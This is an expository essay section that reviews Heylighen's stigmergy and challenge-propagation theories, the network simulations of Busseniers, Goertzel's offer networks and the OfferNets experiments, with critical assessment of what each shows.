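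Heylighen could reply that his definition requires only that the trace of one action stimulates another, and sets no upper limit on the agent's intelligence. A homeowner who sees a damp wall and repairs it is responding to the state of the house, however carefully she plans the repair. By this definition, Wikipedia still counts as an example of stigmergy. But if its editors also plan, its success doesn't show that traces alone were enough to coordinate the work.

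Besides the text itself, Wikipedia's editors rely on discussion pages, written policies, and administrators who can block disruptive users. When two editors disagree about which country started a war, each can keep undoing the other's changes, and the visible trace then prolongs the quarrel. A common solution is to report both views and say who holds them. Not everyone who reads the page will think of this, so editors have to learn it, just as they have to learn to judge a sentence by its accuracy and not by its value as propaganda.

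Linux, the open-source operating system, is harder to explain by stigmergy. Programmers anywhere can read the code and propose a change, but a hierarchy of maintainers, with Linus Torvalds at the top, decides what goes in. The code may well stimulate the proposals, but choosing among them involves the sort of control that stigmergy is supposed to make unnecessary. Without such control, a shared program would quickly stop working because everyone could change it at will.

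Bolici, Howison and Crowston (2016), in *Stigmergic coordination in FLOSS development teams*, give a more balanced account of work on free/libre and open-source software (FLOSS). They study dependencies, the points where one programmer's change affects another's work. Software researchers had mostly studied how teams remove dependencies by planning the components in advance, or adjust to them as they arise. Bolici and colleagues add coordination through the shared code itself, and find that it works together with explicit coordination. This fits Linux better than a choice between stigmergy and hierarchy does. It also lets researchers investigate how much of a team's coordination goes through the code and how much through discussion, rather than classify the team as one type or the other.

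### Does the definition cover too much?

Heylighen's two papers opened and closed *Human-Human Stigmergy* (2015), a special issue of *Cognitive Systems Research* that also included work by Bolici and colleagues. In another contribution, *Social Cognition, Artefacts, and Stigmergy Revisited* (2016), Tarja Susi reports complaints that definitions of stigmergy are vague and too general. She cites Heylighen among those who complained, and he intended his own definition to fix the problem. Susi also describes attempts to narrow the concept for human use, such as "cognitive stigmergy", in which agents interpret the tools and documents around them instead of merely reacting. This would answer part of the objection about Wikipedia.

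Heylighen defines stigmergy clearly enough, but very broadly. He includes self-organizing chemical reactions, in which one reaction leaves a product in the solution that sets off another. It is hard to see what work the molecules are coordinating. *Introduction to stigmergy*, by Stigmergic Systems, gives the borderline example of a car on a muddy track. Ruts left by earlier cars pull the wheels off the driver's chosen course, and the car deepens the ruts for the next driver. Stigmergic Systems classes this as passive stigmergy and considers it very close to a purely physical process. A river that deepens its own bed is even closer. A definition that covers the river also covers nearly every process whose results affect its later course.

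Heylighen counts even simple cases as stigmergy because he wants to show how sophisticated forms could have developed from rudimentary ones. He sees stigmergy as "a space of continuous variations on a single theme". In the 2026 essay, he compares it to energy, feedback, gravitation and natural selection, ideas that once seemed obscure and are now indispensable.

Those ideas are also very general, but they are valued because people could derive results from them. Newton's law of gravitation gives the strength of a force, whereas the definition of stigmergy gives no comparable result. To predict how long an ant trail will outlast the food, someone has to supply the rates of deposit and evaporation, and these rates don't apply to a wasp's funnel or an encyclopedia. The definition helps a researcher notice that ants and editors may have something in common, but each case needs a separate model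 to explain it.

Researchers can test whether a trace matters in a particular case by tampering with it, as the experimenter did with the wasp's mud. For example, they could remove the "citation needed" notes from a random half of a set of Wikipedia articles and count the references editors add to each half over the following months. If the counts were the same, those notes would not be coordinating anything, even though they fit the definition.

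## What happened when the models were simulated and put to use?

Challenge propagation was easier to program than stigmergy because the 2012 specification already described it numerically. The GBI built a prototype in Matlab, a numerical programming environment, and reported that distributed intelligence rose under the model's assumptions.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model equates distributed intelligence with the total benefit that agents extract, and that benefit also strengthens the links between them. Suppose A's links to B and C in the clubhouse both start at 1, so A is equally likely to choose either. B gains 1.5 from what A passes on and C gains 2.5, an average of 2. If A tries each once and each link grows by the benefit, the links reach 2.5 and 3.5. A now chooses C more often, and the average benefit rises to about 2.08. This rise follows from the updating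 rule, whatever the agents or challenges are like.

Someone who heard Heylighen present the work in 2014 wrote in the comments on *Towards a Global Brain* that the simulation seemed to support a "relatively unproblematic assumption", that coordination increases benefits.

A rise isn't quite inevitable in the full model. C's queue may grow until B would have been the better choice, or early luck may tie A to a mediocre partner. A simulation could therefore be informative if it compared learned links with fixed ones, or counted how many tasks with known answers the network solved.

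The group also planned to test the model against real messages on Twitter, Facebook and email. Such data could show whether people forward more to contacts who seemed pleased with earlier messages, although researchers would have to infer the benefit from replies or "likes". The test does not appear to have been published. Heylighen described challenge propagation again in 2017 in *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, where he supported it with theoretical papers and did not mention a comparison with real messages.

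### Three networks of 121 agents

Evo Busseniers, a co-author of the 2012 specification, ran simpler simulations in 2014 to find out how the shape of a network affects coordination. They compared three networks of 121 nodes. The hierarchical network consists of groups within groups, each with a leader linked to every member, so the top leader is linked to every other node. The non-hierarchical network also has some well-connected nodes, but their neighbours are as likely to be linked to each other as any other node's neighbours are. The third network links nodes at random.

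In the first model, each agent has a shade of grey between 0 (black) and 1 (white). At every step, its shade moves halfway towards the average shade of its neighbours. Its fitness is high when its shade is close to theirs, so fitness measures local agreement. Busseniers also measured how much each agent's shade differed from those in the rest of the network.

| | Hierarchical | Non-hierarchical | Random |
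|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 1,025 | 928 | 1,025 |
| Alignment: mean fitness | 131.7 | 124.4 | 92.0 |
| Alignment: standard deviation of fitness | 60.3 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| Alignment: mean difference from the whole network | 0.0353 | 0.0126 | 0.0078 |
| Exchange without propagation: mean gain in fitness | 3.21 | 3.17 | 3.07 |
| Exchange with propagation: mean gain in fitness | 10.50 | 7.86 | 7.01 |
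| Exchange with propagation: standard deviation of gain | 16.58 | 6.73 | 3.00 |

The hierarchical network had the highest mean fitness but the worst overall alignment, and the random network had the reverse. In the hierarchy, members of each group agreed with one another, but the groups drifted apart. Their leaders, who were between groups of different shades, had the lowest fitness. The links in Heylighen's theory also respond to local benefit, which may rise while the system as a whole remains poorly coordinated.

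The fitness figures should be read with some caution, because the differences between the networks depend partly on when the simulation stops. Under this rule, any connected network eventually settles on a single shade, which is perfect agreement.

Busseniers also tested how well the networks survive the loss of nodes. Random losses did the hierarchy little harm. The greatest distance between any two of its nodes stayed the same until the network broke up at the 68th removal, whereas distances in the random network began to grow after about ten. But when Busseniers removed the best-connected nodes first, the hierarchy fell apart at the sixth removal, sooner than either of the other networks. Busseniers suggests that civil wars may follow the same pattern. The chaos after a leader's fall, which people cite as a reason to have leaders, may come from a structure that depended on one. The simulation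 makes this conceivable, but it doesn't include factions or fighting.

The second model is closer to challenge propagation. Each agent needs certain products and turns them into waste that its neighbours may need, much as one species feeds on what another leaves behind. At every step, an agent tries ten random changes to its needs and adopts the best one if it improves its fitness, the number of useful products its neighbours offer. In the version without propagation, agents produce waste from all the products they need, even those they have not received, whereas with propagation they can pass on only waste made from products they have received.

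Propagation more than doubled the average gain in all three networks and more than tripled it in the hierarchy. An agent that found more to use also produced more for its neighbours, so the improvement spread. Gains also became much more unequal. In the hierarchy, the standard deviation of gains exceeded the mean, and the agents with the most neighbours gained most. Part of that advantage comes from the scoring, which counts the same product again for every neighbour that offers it. Busseniers acknowledges that counting each product once would make more sense.

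These are related toy models and do not test the 2012 specification. Their links never change, so the models can't show whether a network learns to send challenges to the right agents. Busseniers considers adding agents that only pass products on, and asks whether they need a benefit of their own, a question the office example left open. Busseniers also sketches an economy in which agents give surplus products to whoever needs them and drop neighbours who take a lot and supply little, but does not work out the details.

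### Exchange without money

A more ambitious application Heylighen had in mind was the offer network, which Ben Goertzel had proposed in 2015 as the basis of an economy without money. Heylighen connected it with challenge propagation by treating offers as opportunities and demands as problems, so that both are challenges.

Ordinary barter requires two people who each want what the other has. A baker who wants a haircut cannot trade with a hairdresser who wants her garden dug, or with a gardener who wants bread. But the three can all get what they want if the bread goes to the gardener, the gardener digs the garden and the hairdresser cuts the baker's hair. Goertzel represents such conditions as rules of the form A → B, meaning that someone will give B in return for A:

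- Gardener: bread → garden work
- Hairdresser: garden work → haircut
- Baker: haircut → bread

A program can find the loop by backward or forward chaining. Backward chaining starts with a demand, here the baker's wish for a haircut. The program looks for a rule that yields a haircut and finds that it requires garden work, then looks for a rule that yields garden work and finds that it requires bread, which the baker can supply. Forward chaining starts with the bread and follows the rules to see what it can lead to. Heylighen would also use forward chaining to find uses for waste. For example, grape seeds left over from winemaking can become oil, which somebody can use to make food.

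The program would search a public database of everyone's rules, because Heylighen considers challenge propagation between acquaintances slow and unreliable. This changes the theory, since agents in the 2012 model gradually learn whom to ask, whereas here they post an offer or a demand and a program does most of the searching. The proposal resembles the noticeboard in the clubhouse more than A's choice between B and C, and an offer in the database could count as a trace in a medium. Heylighen mentions stigmergy in the paper, but mainly as a way to motivate and coordinate contributors.

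Heylighen illustrates the practical difficulties with a party whose host wants live piano music. The network needs the information that this requires a pianist and a piano. It then has to find a pianist who lives nearby and likes the other guests, and a guest with a piano to lend. Moving the piano requires a truck, a driver and someone to help lift it. Every person and object has to fall into a category that the program recognizes, and Heylighen considered ordinary language too ambiguous for this. Language models have since reduced this problem because they can interpret requests in everyday words, but they don't make it easier to find people willing to help.

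Heylighen also expected a universal protocol to absorb the separate sharing platforms, as the Internet absorbed earlier computer networks. At present, someone who lends out a room on one site earns no credit towards a ride on another. But platforms make money by keeping their users, so they have good reason to resist a protocol that would let those users leave, which is a weakness in the comparison that he partly recognizes.

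### Could offer networks end poverty?

Heylighen writes that an offer network could in principle resolve poverty, inequality and several other problems of capitalism. He begins with a real defect of markets. A woman who falls ill and loses her job needs more help, but her demand in the market falls because she has less money. An offer network would record her needs regardless of what she can pay.

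Recording a need does not ensure that it is met, because the rules of exchange still require the person in need to give something that another person in the loop wants. Someone with nothing to offer is hardly better off than someone with no money. Heylighen therefore adds a surplus of unconditional gifts. He expects it to come from altruism, from information that people can copy for free, and from automation, which he thought would create an abundance of goods within a couple of decades. If this is not enough, a tax would pay for a "universal basic offer" of food, shelter, medical care and education. People and firms with more than they need could later contribute services instead. For example, a builder could put up some social housing without charge.

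In this plan, most of the reduction in poverty would come from the gifts and taxes, and much less from matching offers. A government could levy the same tax and hand out cash. Heylighen objects that recipients might spend cash on drugs, alcohol or guns, but that is a reason to provide goods directly, which governments can do without an offer network.

Reputation would replace money as the main incentive. People who give more would gain reputation and have their own demands met more easily, while those who abuse the system would lose reputation. Heylighen takes this idea from small gift economies, where neighbours know who is lazy and who is ill. A worldwide system would have to get that knowledge from data.

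A reputation system could also recreate the feedback that Heylighen blames on money. A person with a large house and plenty of spare time can give more, so she gains reputation, receives more and can then give even more. Heylighen would weight each person's judgements by that person's own reputation, which could make the advantage grow faster. He thinks this would still be more balanced and harder to corrupt than judgement by a central authority, but he does not compare the two.

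Heylighen also uses the reputation system to address harm to outsiders. He imagines selling his farm to a company that builds a factory, which suits both parties but brings the neighbours noise and pollution. In an offer network, people who cause such harm would lose reputation, making it harder for them to get what they want. This partly solves the problem of the farmer who floods the village downstream, provided that somebody traces the water back to his field and that the people whose opinions affect his reputation care about the village.

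Most of the evidence for this comes from similar cases. Donations show that people can be generous, seller ratings have helped to keep online traders honest, and some communities have managed without money. Each case makes one part of the plan more plausible, but none shows that the parts would work together across a whole economy. Heylighen is more cautious about the system than about its benefits. He calls it "little more than a promising idea" and expects it to take several decades to implement.

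### Searching for hidden chains

Viktoras Veitas, another co-author of the 2012 specification, turned a simplified version into software called OfferNets. It was the main practical demonstration in Veitas's doctoral thesis, *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems* (2019). Heylighen supervised the thesis and Goertzel sat on the examining committee. SingularityNET, an AI organization that Goertzel founded, helped fund the research and put records of the experiments online.

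Veitas describes the approach as stigmergic computing. The software represents agents and the items they exchange as points in a graph, a network of linked points. Programs add links as they find matches, and other programs can then follow those links. The graph is the medium and the new links are the traces, so the working system combines stigmergy with the matching of offers.

The experiments test whether the search for matches needs a central overview. A centralized program can compare every item with every other, which with one item per agent means 79,800 pairs for 400 agents and 319,600 for 800. Doubling the agents therefore roughly quadruples the work. A decentralized search starts from one agent and explores only its connections, so it has less to examine but may miss a good match far from that agent in the network.

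SingularityNET's *Experiment #1* compares the two on a puzzle with a known answer. The program first creates a network of agents who know each other, either at random or in a "small world", where a few steps connect any two agents. It then makes a list of items that would form a chain if correctly connected, and gives each item to a random agent. One search has to connect items similar enough to match, and another has to find closed loops of exchange. Because the experimenter planted the chain, they can check whether a search has found it. The 2012 model measures total benefit, which provides no such independent standard.

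SingularityNET's *Experiment 2* used 400 agents and chains of 5, 10 or 20 items, on both kinds of network. *Experiment 3* repeated the design with 800 agents. Its settings allow 36 combinations, but the run crashed after 23 simulations. In the thesis, Veitas examines how the results depend on search depth, network shape and the number of links, and how search time changes with network size.

These measurements all concern search efficiency, and SingularityNET's *OfferNet(s) Electronic Lab Notebook* describes the work as small-scale testing. After a chain is found, the people in it must still keep their promises for the exchange to succeed. If each person does so 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a loop of 5 succeeds about 77 per cent of the time and a loop of 20 about 36 per cent. Money avoids this problem, since a baker who has been paid can get a haircut whether or not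 the gardener turns up. Heylighen's surplus of gifts might fill some of the gaps, but tests with planted chains cannot show how large that surplus would have to be.

### How others used the models

Some of the earliest uses came from within the GBI. Cadell Last, a GBI researcher, applied challenge propagation to the future of governance and religion in *Global Brain and the Future of Human Society* (2014). Last predicted some changes and recommended others, and offered the article as a starting point for discussion. The article extends the theory to new subjects but does not test it, because its forecasts cover the rest of the century and cannot yet be checked.

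In the same year, Veitas and Weinbaum, who had helped write the 2012 specification, published *Cognitive Development of the Web* (2014), which describes agents that form temporary coalitions instead of handing a challenge from one to the next. Agents that find the same event relevant act together and then disband. They are more likely to regroup if they succeeded, but their ties weaken with disuse, which keeps them free to form new groups. This suits tasks such as lifting the piano, where several people have to act at once.

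Veitas and Weinbaum also disagree with the idea of one planetary mind. They prefer a global brain that serves as a platform for many competing and cooperating groups, because a single entity might become a dead end. They favour distributed governance for the same reason, but decline to prescribe a particular form.

Outside the institute, the 2014 article on challenge propagation attracted some interest from people in online education. OLDaily, Stephen Downes's newsletter on online learning, covered it. *Challenge propagation*, a review on Athabasca University's community site, welcomed the article as a basis for connectivism, a theory of learning that locates knowledge in the connections of a network. The reviewer doubted the Wikipedia and Linux examples but called the shift of focus from the agent to the challenge "a brilliant idea".

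Stigmergy found an audience more easily because researchers studying insects, software and human cooperation were already using the concept. They could adopt or dispute Heylighen's definition without accepting his claims about a global brain. Challenge propagation is harder to adopt in part because it combines a definition of benefit, a rule for passing on what remains of a challenge and a rule for strengthening links.

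Heylighen mentions neither model by name in his single-author 2026 paper on the origin of values. He cites his earlier work on offer networks for the idea of the global brain, and still expects distributed intelligence to grow as people and AI systems exchange information and make up for each other's limitations. He considers this more likely than an AI becoming vastly more intelligent by repeatedly improving itself.

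Heylighen argues in the paper that language models have no goals of their own and work towards goals their users set. If he is right, a language model in a challenge propagation network of the 2012 kind would have to take its needs from the person it serves, and a link to it should grow only when that person benefits. An assistant that passes a question to another program would then have to find out whether the answer helped its user before it could learn where to send the next question.
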